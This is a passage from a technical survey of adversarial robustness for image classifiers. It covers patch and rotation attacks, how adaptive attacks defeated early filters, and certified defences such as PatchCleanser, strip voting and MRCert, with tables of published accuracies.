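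- A rotation or shift moves the strong feature to one of N positions. With shifts of up to 3 pixels each way, N is 7 × 7 = 49. A classifier that reads the original position now finds a weak feature there, which is little better than a coin toss.

A classifier that ignored all N positions and relied on the remaining weak features would be unaffected by rotations and shifts, but the pixel attack would succeed. The theorem shows that any classifier for this problem has an error rate, averaged over the two attacks, of at least ½ minus a term that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so no classifier can do much better than guessing when N is large.

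The proof requires the weak features to be independent and interchangeable, so that moving them around changes nothing, and the strong feature to be a single value that is hard to find among the noise once it has moved. In a photograph, by contrast, the parts of a cat move together when the picture shifts, and the cat is still easy to find. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data, and they offer the theorem as a possible explanation for what happens on real images.

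On real images, researchers have only observed a trade-off, and better training might reduce it. Tramèr and Boneh's combined networks reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised the training images because they failed to learn features that resisted both attacks. They also point out a method that the networks didn't learn. On CIFAR-10, a program could check for the black corners that rotation leaves, then send those images to the rotation specialist and the rest to the pixel specialist. This would remove the trade-off in average accuracy over the two attacks, though an attacker could respond by filling in the corners.

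Sun and colleagues found that stronger PGD training reduced resistance to affine attacks, which is another sign of a conflict. To look for a cause, they mapped which pixels most affected each network's output. In PGD-trained networks these pixels were few and lay mostly along the outlines of objects, while in networks trained on affine attacks they were spread more evenly over the image. The maps suggest that the two kinds of training favour different features, but they don't show that a network couldn't learn both.

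To address this, Sun and colleagues propose Pareto adversarial training, which treats ordinary accuracy and each kind of robustness as separate goals to be balanced. The method searches for a set of Pareto optimal networks, meaning that no other network does better on one goal without doing worse on another. A defender can then choose the network with the preferred balance. They report that the method outperforms other ways of combining the attacks, but the defender must still compromise between the goals.

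Zhang and Wang dispute Engstrom and colleagues' view that pixel and spatial robustness are unrelated. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on pixel changes and small warps together, with the same limits on each as in their tests, and it scored 64.0% against pixel changes and 68.0% against warps. A comparable network trained only on pixel changes scored 58.4% against them, and one trained only on warps scored 65.7% against warps. Training on warps alone also gave some resistance to pixel changes.

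Part of this disagreement disappears when the attacks are considered separately. Zhang and Wang's warps moved each pixel by at most 0.3 pixels, far less than a 30-degree rotation moves most pixels, and Sun and colleagues also found that resistance to warps and to pixel changes rise together. The 64.0% is also too high, because that network's accuracy against pixel changes fell to 52.7% when Zhang and Wang ran PGD for 100 steps instead of 20. They report 53.1% for it against both attacks combined, but an attacker who may use both can always use pixel changes alone, so the true figure can't be above 52.7%. A network trained on smaller pixel changes and warps held up much better, scoring 68.7% against 20 steps of PGD and 67.5% against 100.

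### Training on patches

Training on small pixel changes doesn't protect well against patches. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested networks trained on such changes, generated by projected gradient descent (PGD), against digital versions of Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames and Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers. The best PGD-trained network was less than 40% accurate against strong attacks with the frames and less than 50% accurate against the stickers. On unaltered faces its accuracy was below 70%, about 20 points lower than the original network's.

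They also tried randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. It scored slightly above 60% against the stickers, but below 20% even against fairly weak attacks with the frames. The sticker test used only 40 stop signs, so each sign changes the score by 2.5 percentage points and small differences mean little.

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Pixel attacks might be too hard for any training to resist, or they might be the wrong attacks to train on. The same networks did much better against the pixel attacks they had trained on, which supports the second explanation.

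Wu and colleagues instead trained networks against the rectangular occlusion attack, a general stand-in for physical attacks such as eyeglass frames and road-sign stickers. Such attacks cover part of the object, and the covered area can vary in shape and position but must stay small to avoid suspicion. For each training image, the program chooses the position and contents of a fixed-size rectangle to try to maximise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Wu and colleagues report that the resulting networks were highly robust to the physical attacks they studied, although neither glasses nor groups of stickers are rectangular.

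Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, likewise optimised the patch's position during training. Kimhi and colleagues' tests showed that a patch causes far more errors at its best position than at a random one, so training on randomly placed patches would seldom include the worst cases, just as random rotations seldom include the worst angle. Rao and colleagues report significantly better robustness on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German road-sign photographs. Unlike PGD training, their method did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

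That last result makes sense because a patch leaves most of the image intact. The network can learn to use the rest of the object, whereas small pixel changes affect every feature at once. But a defender has to choose a patch size for training, and good results at that size are weak evidence of robustness to a larger patch or several patches.

### How adaptive attacks defeated early filters

A filter is more convenient than retraining because it can sit in front of any existing classifier. Two early filters relied on differences between optimised patches and ordinary parts of a photograph.

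Digital watermarking (Hayes, 2018) uses the gradient of the classifier's loss, which is often unusually large around a patch, and masks areas where large values cluster. Local gradient smoothing (Naseer et al., 2019) reduces pixel values where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. It multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, where g measures how sharply the image changes at that pixel and λ sets the strength of the filter. With λ = 1, a pixel of 0.8 in a busy area with g = 0.9 drops to 0.08, while one in a smooth area with g = 0 stays the same.

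Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested both filters on ImageNet with patches in the corners of the image. They first used an ordinary gradient attack that ignored the filter, and got results close to the published ones. Then they treated the filter and the classifier as a single model and optimised the patch against that. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

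| Filter | Patch size | Attack ignores the filter | Attack accounts for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing | 42 by 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Gradient smoothing | 60 by 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42 by 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 60 by 60 | 45% | 5% |

The adaptive attacks were simple. Most of gradient smoothing is an ordinary multiplication, so the attacker can compute gradients through it. Watermarking includes a masking step with no useful gradient. Chiang and colleagues applied that step normally when running the model forwards, but computed the gradient as if the step changed nothing. This approximation was good enough to find patches that worked despite the masking.

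Naseer and colleagues had already claimed that gradient smoothing resisted this kind of approximation, so an adaptive test by a defence's own designers may not be strong enough. Chiang and colleagues concluded that defenders need proofs, and then developed the first certified defence against patches.

### Filters from 2026

*PatchBlock* is a filter for small devices such as those in cars and surveillance cameras. As Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) describe it in *PatchBlock*, it works in three stages:

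1. Cut the image into windows about 50 pixels wide, and measure how much the pixel values in each window reveal about those in neighbouring windows. This quantity, called mutual information, tends to be abnormally high where there is a patch.
2. Split the windows repeatedly into groups with similar statistics. Unusual windows end up alone after only a few splits, and the program marks the most unusual 1%.
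3. Simplify the marked windows by discarding 10% to 15% of their detail, and put them back into the image.

Against Brown and colleagues' patch on ImageNet, the filter raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 3.0% to 68.7% and a vision transformer's from 0% to 77.9%. The networks scored 79.5% and 83.9% without a patch or filter. Results against Karmon and colleagues' patch were similar. The filter took about 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop and 0.32 seconds on the smallest device.

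Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that their attacker knows the defence, and concede that adaptive attacks may reduce its protection. But they report results only for standard attacks, which take no account of the filter. Patches have high mutual information when nobody has designed them to avoid it, just as they had sharp edges before Chiang and colleagues' attack. An adaptive attacker could add a penalty for unusual windows to the patch's loss, and the published results don't show how well the filter would work against such a patch.

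The comparison with older filters has the same weakness. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report a score of 53.9% for gradient smoothing, well below their own filter's score but far above the 14% or less that gradient smoothing scored against Chiang and colleagues' adaptive attack. A ranking based on ready-made patches may therefore be a poor guide to which filter would work best against an attacker who studied it.

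Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive attacks in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. Their filter compares neighbouring pixels, then the averages of larger and larger blocks, so it can detect strong contrast in both fine and coarse patterns. It blurs every area where the contrast exceeds a threshold. They paired it with a detector adversarially trained on small pixel changes, expecting the filter to stop high-contrast patterns and the training to deal with faint ones.

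The task was to find people in photographs. Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. They designed three attacks against their own filter:

| Adaptive attack | Filter with an ordinary detector | Filter with an adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise the patch through the filter and detector | 71.7% | 90.0% |
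| Also penalise the contrast that the filter measures | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| Keep the whole patch below the contrast threshold | 58.8% | 92.7% |

The low-contrast patch evaded the filter and fooled the ordinary detector most effectively, but was least effective against the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained detector scored 55.5% without a filter, so both parts of the defence contributed. Against a larger patch printed across a simulated T-shirt, the full defence scored 62.0%. The best older defence, tested adaptively with the same detector, scored 42.0%.

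These results are much better evidence than tests with ready-made patches, but the argument behind the defence has a gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small pixel change can produce only low contrast in the filter's measurements, then wrongly infer that a low-contrast pattern must be a small pixel change. A plain grey square has almost no internal contrast, yet it can change the pixels beneath it by half the full range. The defence withstood the low-contrast patches they tried, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it would withstand others.

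The results do not transfer directly to image classifiers. Blurring a T-shirt does little to stop a detector from recognising a person, because the person's outline is still visible, but a classifier distinguishing two dog breeds may need the detail that the filter removes.

A third approach detects patches without removing them. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell patched images from clean ones, using the internal features that standard networks compute. The patches were the ten published by Pintor and colleagues. When the training and test images carried the same patch, the best combination of features and classifier was right about 99% of the time. When the test images carried one of the other nine patches, the best average accuracy was 76.9% on ImageNet and 79.9% on COCO, another photograph collection. Adding random noise to the images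 lowered these accuracies by another 5 or 6 points.

Kumar and Agarwal warn that the near-perfect scores on familiar patches can give "a false sense of security". Their test on unfamiliar patches may also be too easy, because Pintor and colleagues' ten patches differ mainly in their target label. An attacker could build a patch by another method, or optimise one to avoid detection, which Kumar and Agarwal's main experiments did not try. Wu and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector does not settle what the system should do next. A website can reject a suspicious upload, but a car that detects a patch on a road sign still has to decide whether to stop.

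## Proofs of robustness to patches

Testing a defence shows only how well it works against the attacks someone has tried, and both early filters failed when Chiang and colleagues tried a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given test image, it outputs the right label whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed, as long as the attacker uses only one patch no larger than a known size. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the model's weights and every detail of the defence.

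### What a certificate covers

If a method certifies 62 of 100 test images, the other 38 aren't all vulnerable. The classifier mislabels some of them without any attack, and others are safe although the method can't prove it.

Xiang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images to compare the accuracy of PatchCleanser, their certified defence, under attack with the accuracy they could prove. Its accuracy was 77.2% under an attack with 100 steps at one random position, and 69.9% under one with 200 steps at ten positions. The same attacks reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 1.7% and 0%. They proved that no attack with a patch of that size can push PatchCleanser's accuracy below 63.6%.

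The check needs the image's true label, so researchers can run it on a test set but not on new photographs once the classifier is in use. Certified accuracy therefore estimates how often the defence will hold on similar images, but does not guarantee that it will hold on any particular new image.

*PatchCensor* (2021) distinguishes certified recovery, which returns the right label despite the patch, from certified detection, which only raises an alarm. Detection is easier to prove. Minority Reports, a detection defence, certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images in Xiang and colleagues' tests, but an attacker can set off its alarm at will and so stop the classifier from answering. The defences below all aim for recovery.

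### Why a confined patch is easier to handle

A patch leaves most of the image untouched, so it can't affect a classifier that sees only an untouched part. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but there are few enough possible positions to account for all of them.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) illustrates the advantage of using a block of pixels rather than scattered ones, with an 8-by-8-pixel image and a 3-by-3 patch. If a classifier uses four pixels chosen at random, the chance that the patch covers at least one of them is 46%. If it uses a random 2-by-2 block instead, the chance is 25%, because only 16 of the 64 possible blocks overlap the patch.

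Using connected regions also makes the proof exact. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to pick 45 scattered pixels from an MNIST image, so a defence built on scattered pixels has to sample them, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. There are only 28 vertical strips of a given width, counting those that wrap around the edge, so a defence built on strips can classify them all.

### Interval bounds

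Chiang and colleagues' defence, the first with a proof of robustness to patches, tracks ranges of values through the network. For a patch at a given position, each pixel under it can have any value from 0 to 1, while the other pixels are fixed. The defence uses these ranges to calculate a lower and an upper bound for every unit in the network. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound for every other class, no patch at that position can change the label. The defence then repeats this check for every other position.

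For example, a three-pixel image has values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and a one-layer classifier scores the correct class above its rival by 3p₁ + p₂ − p₃, which is 0.9 here. With a patch on the third pixel, this lead stays between 0.7 and 1.7, so the label can't change. With a patch on the first pixel, the lead can range from −0.6 to 2.4, so the label could change, and the image gets no certificate because even one such position rules it out.

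The bounds are exact in this example but loose in a deep network, because the method treats each unit's range separately. If two units equal the same unknown pixel, their difference is always 0, yet interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep its bounds tight by computing the loss from the worst-case lead. A 5-by-5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image, so they trained on only a few positions at a time, chosen at random or by a second network that predicted the worst ones.

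Chiang and colleagues certified an accuracy of 60.4% on MNIST and 30.3% on CIFAR-10 against 5-by-5-pixel patches. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled only 47.8% of unaltered images correctly, and they thought their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

### Voting over strips

Levine and Feizi's defence classifies an image many times, each time using one vertical strip and blanking out the rest. The network predicts a label from each strip, and the defence returns the most common label. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so if strips can wrap around the edge, there are 32 of them, one starting at each column.

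A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + s − 1 strips of width s, so a 5-pixel patch can touch at most eight 4-pixel strips. The attacker can at most switch all eight votes from the right label to one rival, which reduces the right label's lead by 16. A lead of more than 16 votes therefore can't be overturned. If "cat" has 25 votes and "dog" has 7, the worst patch leaves "cat" ahead by 17 to 15. With 24 votes to 8, a patch could force a tie at 16, and the tie-breaking rule would decide the outcome.

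The classifier can also abstain on a strip that gives no strong evidence for any class. On MNIST, where many strips are entirely black, this raised the best certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2% on the images used for tuning.

On CIFAR-10, voting certified 57.6% of images and labelled 83.8% of unaltered ones correctly, far better than interval bounds, but it did slightly worse than they did on MNIST. Its main weakness was on ImageNet, where a narrow strip often isn't enough to recognise an object among 1,000 classes. Against a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of images, and accuracy without an attack was 44.6%. They used strips 25 pixels wide, so a patch could touch 66 of them, and the right label had to lead by more than 132 votes.

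*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) kept the voting rule but changed the network that classifies the strips. A vision transformer can skip the blank tiles, while a convolutional network has to process the whole frame. This made voting faster and more accurate. With a 32-by-32 patch on ImageNet, clean accuracy rose to 69.3% and certified accuracy to 38.3%.

### Small receptive fields

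A network can also be designed to limit how many of its internal features a patch can affect. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) point out that each of ResNet-50's final features has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the image, so a patch can affect most of them. They instead used networks with receptive fields as small as 17 by 17. A 224-pixel image has 208 positions for such a field in each direction, and a 32-pixel patch can overlap at most 32 + 17 − 1 = 48 of them. Only about (48/208)² ≈ 5% of the fields can therefore contain any part of the patch.

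Limiting the number of corrupted features isn't enough, because ordinary networks average their features and a few huge values can dominate the average. Suppose 100 features each contribute 1 point to the correct class, and the attacker controls five. The other 95 still give the correct class 95 points, so the five must contribute more than 19 points each to a rival class. PatchGuard removes unusually strong evidence concentrated in one small area before adding up the rest. The proof checks that, on a given image, the defence would remove any large values the attacker used and modest ones would be too weak to change the result.

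PatchGuard certified 26.0% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its clean accuracy was only 54.6%, because a network that processes only a small square of the image at a time cannot use the overall shape of objects.

### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser avoids this loss by masking the image and leaving the classifier unchanged. If a mask hides the whole patch, an ordinary classifier can usually still recognise the object from what remains. The defence needs a set of masks such that at least one covers the patch wherever it is.

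For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks in each direction, Xiang and colleagues set the distance between masks, s, and the mask's width, m, as follows:

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

The brackets mean rounding up. With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and k = 6, s is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and m is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last moved inwards to stay within the image. Using the same six positions for the rows gives 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, each hiding about 8% of the image.

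One of the 36 masked images is now free of the patch, but the defence can't tell which. If 34 of them give "cat", one gives "dog" and one gives "fox", "dog" may come from the clean image, or the attacker may have designed the patch to produce it when partly covered. PatchCleanser settles this with a second round:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, output that label.
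2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn, and classify again. If all the results match the first mask's label, output that label.
3. If no minority label passes, output the majority label.

To certify a test image, the program checks that the classifier gives the right label on the unattacked image under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 pairs in which both masks are the same, or 666 in all.

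Suppose an image passes this check and an attacker then adds a patch. At least one mask, M, covers the patch completely, so the attacked image is identical to the clean one under M.

- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because the image under M gets the right one.
- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round. One of the added masks is M, which hides the patch and leaves a clean image under two masks. The classifier gives that image the right label, so the results disagree.
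- The defence can't fall back on a wrong majority label either. If the majority is wrong, M belongs to the minority. Every image with M and a second mask is clean and gets the right label, so M's label passes the second round and the defence outputs it.

PatchCleanser's proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so the defence can use the best classifier available. With a vision transformer, it certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same network without a defence.

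Certified accuracy by class ranged from 100% for hamsters to 4% for Appenzeller dogs. It was generally higher for larger objects, since a mask can hide a small one completely.

### When a mask hides the answer

Road signs are a hard case for masking, because a small symbol in the middle often determines the class. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With two normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the test images. On the smaller network, each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59% of signs, compared with about 3% for a single mask at the border. None of the 651 speed limit signs passed the certification check, because a limit of 30 looks like a limit of 80 once a mask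 hides the digits.

They then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy on the two networks rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The proof still applies because only the classifier's weights changed. Before this training, the defence lowered accuracy under an actual patch attack, from 76.6% to 74.6% on the larger network.

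Xiang and colleagues had already trained their networks on images with large random squares cut out. On ImageNet this raised ResNet's certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0%, but the vision transformer's only from 59.4% to 62.1%.

### Can one round of masks be enough?

In the worst case, PatchCleanser's computation grows with the square of the number of masks, because every mask may need a second round. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a single round, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks. It arranges the masks so that exactly k of them cover any possible patch, usually with k = 6. If the masked images receive different labels and one label appears exactly k times, the defence outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs the majority label. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image,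 13.4 percentage points above PatchCleanser.

This figure is less well supported by proof than PatchCleanser's. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks it takes to cover every patch position k times. None of them proves that the voting rule then returns the right label, and it is easy to construct a case in which it doesn't. By the paper's formula, the 2% setting uses 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose six of them hide the patch and the classifier outputs "dog", the right label. Under the others, the patch makes it output "cat" 1,169 times and "dog" once. "Dog" now appears seven times and no label appears exactly six times, so the defence outputs "cat". This could plausibly happen, because a mask that covers nearly all of a patch will often restore the right label too.

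One round of masking can prove detection. If a classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask, the masked copies of a patched version can't all get the same wrong label. The 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports certified for detection, so the two figures may rest on similar conditions.

The saving in computation is also smaller than it sounds. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs at most 666 different masked images, and usually only the first 36, while *CertMask* needs all 1,176.

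Xiang and colleagues had already described, with a proof, a version of PatchCleanser in which the number of classifications grows linearly with the number of masks. It starts with any one mask, picks a second that gives a different label, and then applies both together. If the result matches the second mask's label, the second mask replaces the first, which is discarded. Otherwise, the second is discarded. This repeats until all the remaining masks give the same label. On a certified image, the mask that covers the patch is never discarded, because any combination of masks that includes it hides the patch and gives the right label. With 36 masks, this takes at most 36 + 35 = 71 classifications. The certified accuracy is the same as with two full rounds, but clean accuracy is slightly lower, because the method is more likely to settle on a wrong label for images it can't certify.

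### Images that may already carry a patch

All these certificates start from a clean test image, whereas a deployed system receives an image that may already carry a patch. Ideally, the system could also determine whether its output is reliable. It has no access to the true label, but it could check whether any further patch would change the output. The clean original differs from the received image only within one patch-sized area, so the check covers it too. If no variant changes the output, the output must be the same as for the clean original.

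Strip voting can certify the received image directly. In the CIFAR-10 example, if the winning class leads by more than 16 votes on the received image, the clean original must have the same winner. PatchCleanser's check fails when a patch has fooled the classifier, because the mask that covers the patch restores the right label, which disagrees with the label of the unmasked image. PatchCleanser may still output the right label, but it can't certify it.

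Zhou, Wei and colleagues (October 2026), in *MRCert*, solve this by using up to four masks at once. Their defence certifies its output in either of two cases:

- The label of the received image stays the same under every combination of three masks.
- There is one mask after which any three further masks leave the label unchanged. The one mask removes the patch that is already there, and the others allow for a second patch.

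They also prove that if a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, each of its patched versions gets the right label and a certificate. They call such an image round-trip certified.

They compared *MRCert* with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and with VOT, a recent voting defence. The table gives results on ImageNet:

| Patch | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified |
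|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 by 16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 by 16 | *MRCert* | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 by 32 | VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 by 32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 by 32 | *MRCert* | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

With the extra guarantee, *MRCert* certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE, by 14 percentage points against the larger patch. Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images. Of those that then fooled the undefended classifier, *MRCert* returned a correct and certified label for 35.1% with the smaller patch and 24.8% with the larger one, while PatchCURE certified none.

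A certificate from *MRCert* means that the patch did not change the defence's label. The certified label can still be wrong if the defence would have mislabelled the clean photograph.

### Accuracy and cost on ImageNet

The next table compares the defences against a 32-by-32 patch, which covers 2% of a 224-by-224 image. The times in milliseconds are for classifying one image on one graphics processor, except where the table says "to certify". Those times are the average for checking one of the 50,000 validation images, calculated from the total hours that Zhou and colleagues give.

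| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 84.8% | none | 17 ms |
| Strip voting | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| Smoothed vision transformer | 69.3% | 38.3% | no comparable figure |
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | about 3,000 ms to certify |
| PatchCleanser, 4 masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.8% | 62.2% | 672 ms |
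| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | no comparable figure |
| *MRCert* | 81.3% | 39.5% | about 2,400 ms to certify |
| *CertMask* | 84.5% | 75.5%, with no proof for the vote | 1,176 masked images |

The rows come from several papers, with different networks and samples, so differences of a point or two mean little. PatchCleanser's 36-mask row is based on 5,000 images, so it differs slightly from the 62.1% on the full set.

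Better training has raised PatchCleanser's result a little. The extended version of *CertMask* (Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.9% certified and 82.4% clean accuracy for MSGreedyCutout, which it calls the most competitive earlier defence for transformers. Apart from the 75.5%, this is the highest certified accuracy among these results. More than a third of photographs still have no guarantee against a patch covering 2% of the image.

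Much of PatchCleanser's running time comes from repeated classification, since 36 classifications at 17 milliseconds each take about 600 milliseconds. Several processors can share this work. Using fewer masks also saves time, but each mask must then be larger, which is why four masks certify far fewer images than 36.

### Larger, multiple and misjudged patches

A patch only slightly larger than expected can invalidate PatchCleanser's proof. In the example with 64-pixel masks, the first mask covers columns 0 to 63 and the second covers columns 33 to 96. A 33-pixel patch on columns 32 to 64 extends one column beyond each mask. The proof then no longer rules out a successful attack, although a single exposed column may do little harm in practice.

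Defenders can protect themselves by overestimating the patch's size. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch with four times its actual area, clean accuracy barely changed. Certified accuracy fell but stayed above that of the earlier defences. If the patch is in fact larger and the defender knows it, PatchCleanser certifies 46.1% of ImageNet images against a 64-by-64-pixel patch and 20.5% against a 112-by-112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image.

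Strip voting tolerates a wrong assumption about patch size better because its votes don't depend on that assumption. A 6-pixel patch touches nine 4-pixel strips instead of eight, so an image with a lead of more than 18 votes is still safe, without retraining or other changes. Levine and Feizi found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained high for patches of up to 9 by 9 pixels.

These proofs assume a maximum patch size as a share of the image, but an attacker chooses the patch's physical size. A sticker that fills 2% of the image from 10 metres away fills 8% from 5 metres. A defender therefore also has to assume a minimum distance, or accept that the guarantee no longer holds if the camera gets too close.

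A proof for a square patch covers any shape that fits inside the square, as Chiang and colleagues note, but it doesn't cover a long thin patch with the same area. A horizontal line one pixel high and as wide as the image touches every vertical strip, so strip voting's proof fails completely. Xiang and colleagues used masks of six different shapes to account for every rectangle covering up to 1% of the image. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square.

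Robustness to several patches is even harder to prove. To handle two patches, PatchCleanser has to treat every pair of masks as a single mask, and the classifier has to be right under every combination of four masks. On the same 500 images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2% against one patch of 2%. In the CIFAR-10 voting example, two 5-pixel patches could touch 16 strips, so the right label would need to lead by more than 32 votes, which is impossible when only 32 strips vote. Zhou and colleagues report that neither VOT nor PatchCURE could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

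*MRCert*'s certificates for received images also assume a single patch of limited size. If an attacker uses two patches, the variants that the defence checks no longer include the clean original, so it could certify a wrong label. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises a similar objection to voting defences in medical imaging, where flaws in a scan may be irregular, overlapping or spread over several areas.

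A proof of robustness to patches does not guarantee robustness to other attacks. When Levine and Feizi tested their voting defence against small changes to every pixel, its accuracy fell somewhat below that of an undefended network.

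## Proofs of robustness to rotation and scaling

A grid search can prove that a classifier is vulnerable to rotation by finding one angle that causes an error, but it can't prove that the classifier is safe, because it doesn't test the angles between grid points. For example, a search that tests every 2 degrees could find no error at 12 or 14 degrees and miss one at 13. Even a finer grid leaves gaps, and harmful angles are often scattered among harmless ones.

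### From grid points to every angle

Proving robustness at the angles between grid points requires a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change with the angle. The score margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so the label is right whenever the margin is positive. Suppose the margin can change by at most 0.3 per degree. If grid points are 2 degrees apart, every angle in the range is within 1 degree of a grid point, and its margin is at most 0.3 lower than at that point. If the margin exceeds 0.3 at every grid point, the classifier therefore labels the image correctly at every angle in the range.

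This condition is stricter than necessary. If two neighbouring grid points have margins of 0.5 and 0.2, the margin between them can't fall below 0.05, which it would reach by dropping 0.3 per degree for 1.5 degrees from the first point. When this lower bound isn't positive, a program can add a grid point in the middle of the gap and test each half.

The maximum rate of change is called a Lipschitz constant, and the argument holds only if the value used for it is correct. That value can't be established from the grid points alone. Margins of 0.5 at three neighbouring points suggest a rate of zero, but the margin could still drop below zero between them. A strict proof has to derive an upper limit on the rate from the network's weights. Finding the smallest valid limit is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every network, and limits that are easy to calculate are often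 too loose to be useful for a deep network.

### Why so few parameters are still difficult

As the angle changes, the rotated image traces a curve through a space with one dimension per pixel value, or 150,528 dimensions for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel as a weighted average of four original pixels, and both the choice of those four and their weights depend on the angle. For a pixel 100 pixels from the centre, rotating the image by up to 30 degrees in either direction moves the sampling point along an arc of about 105 pixels, and the pixel's brightness varies with the image detail along that arc.

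*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that the possible inputs have a simple formula for patches and small pixel changes, but not for geometric transformations. Programs that prove robustness to rotation therefore usually work with a larger, simpler set that contains every rotated image. This set also includes images that no rotation produces, and the proof can fail if the classifier misclassifies one of them.

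A proof also applies only to the methods it assumes for interpolating pixels and filling the corners that rotation leaves empty. Tilting a camera involves neither step, so a proof about software rotation applies only approximately to photos from a tilted camera.

### Testing every distinct image

The most direct proof tests every image that a rotation can produce. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) does this with a tool called VeriVis, which assumes that the software rounds each position to the nearest pixel instead of interpolating. As the angle grows, a pixel's rounded position changes only when its exact position crosses a line halfway between two pixels. VeriVis calculates the angles of all these crossings. They divide the range into intervals that each produce a single image, so VeriVis tests one image per interval.

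For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, a 224-by-224 image has at most 95,496 angles to test. Testing them all on VGG-19 took about 12 minutes per photograph. This method gives a strict proof without access to the network's weights. On ten ImageNet photographs, an average of about 25,000 of these rotations changed VGG-19's label. Pei and colleagues also report verifying an average of about 31.7% of images, but that figure covers three simple filters and mirror reflection, not rotation.

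Enumeration becomes slow when an attacker can combine transformations. Adding the 400 shifts that Pei and colleagues considered would raise the time per photograph from 12 minutes to more than three days. Bilinear interpolation is a bigger problem because it makes pixel values change almost continuously with the angle. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) describes enumeration as infeasible in that case.

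### Bounds on every pixel

Interval bounds, which Chiang and colleagues used for patches, can also cover a range of angles, but they don't account for how pixels change together. Suppose that over 1 degree of rotation, one pixel brightens steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 while another darkens steadily from 0.8 to 0.2. If the margin is the sum of the two pixels minus 0.9, it is 0.1 at every angle. Interval bounds only restrict each pixel to between 0.2 and 0.8, which allows a margin as low as −0.5, so the proof fails.

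Linear bounds express each pixel as a function of the angle. If t is the fraction of the degree covered, the pixels are 0.2 + 0.6t and 0.8 − 0.6t. The t terms cancel when the pixels are added, so the proof succeeds. Interval bounds can also succeed, but only if the program splits the degree into at least seven parts and checks each one separately.

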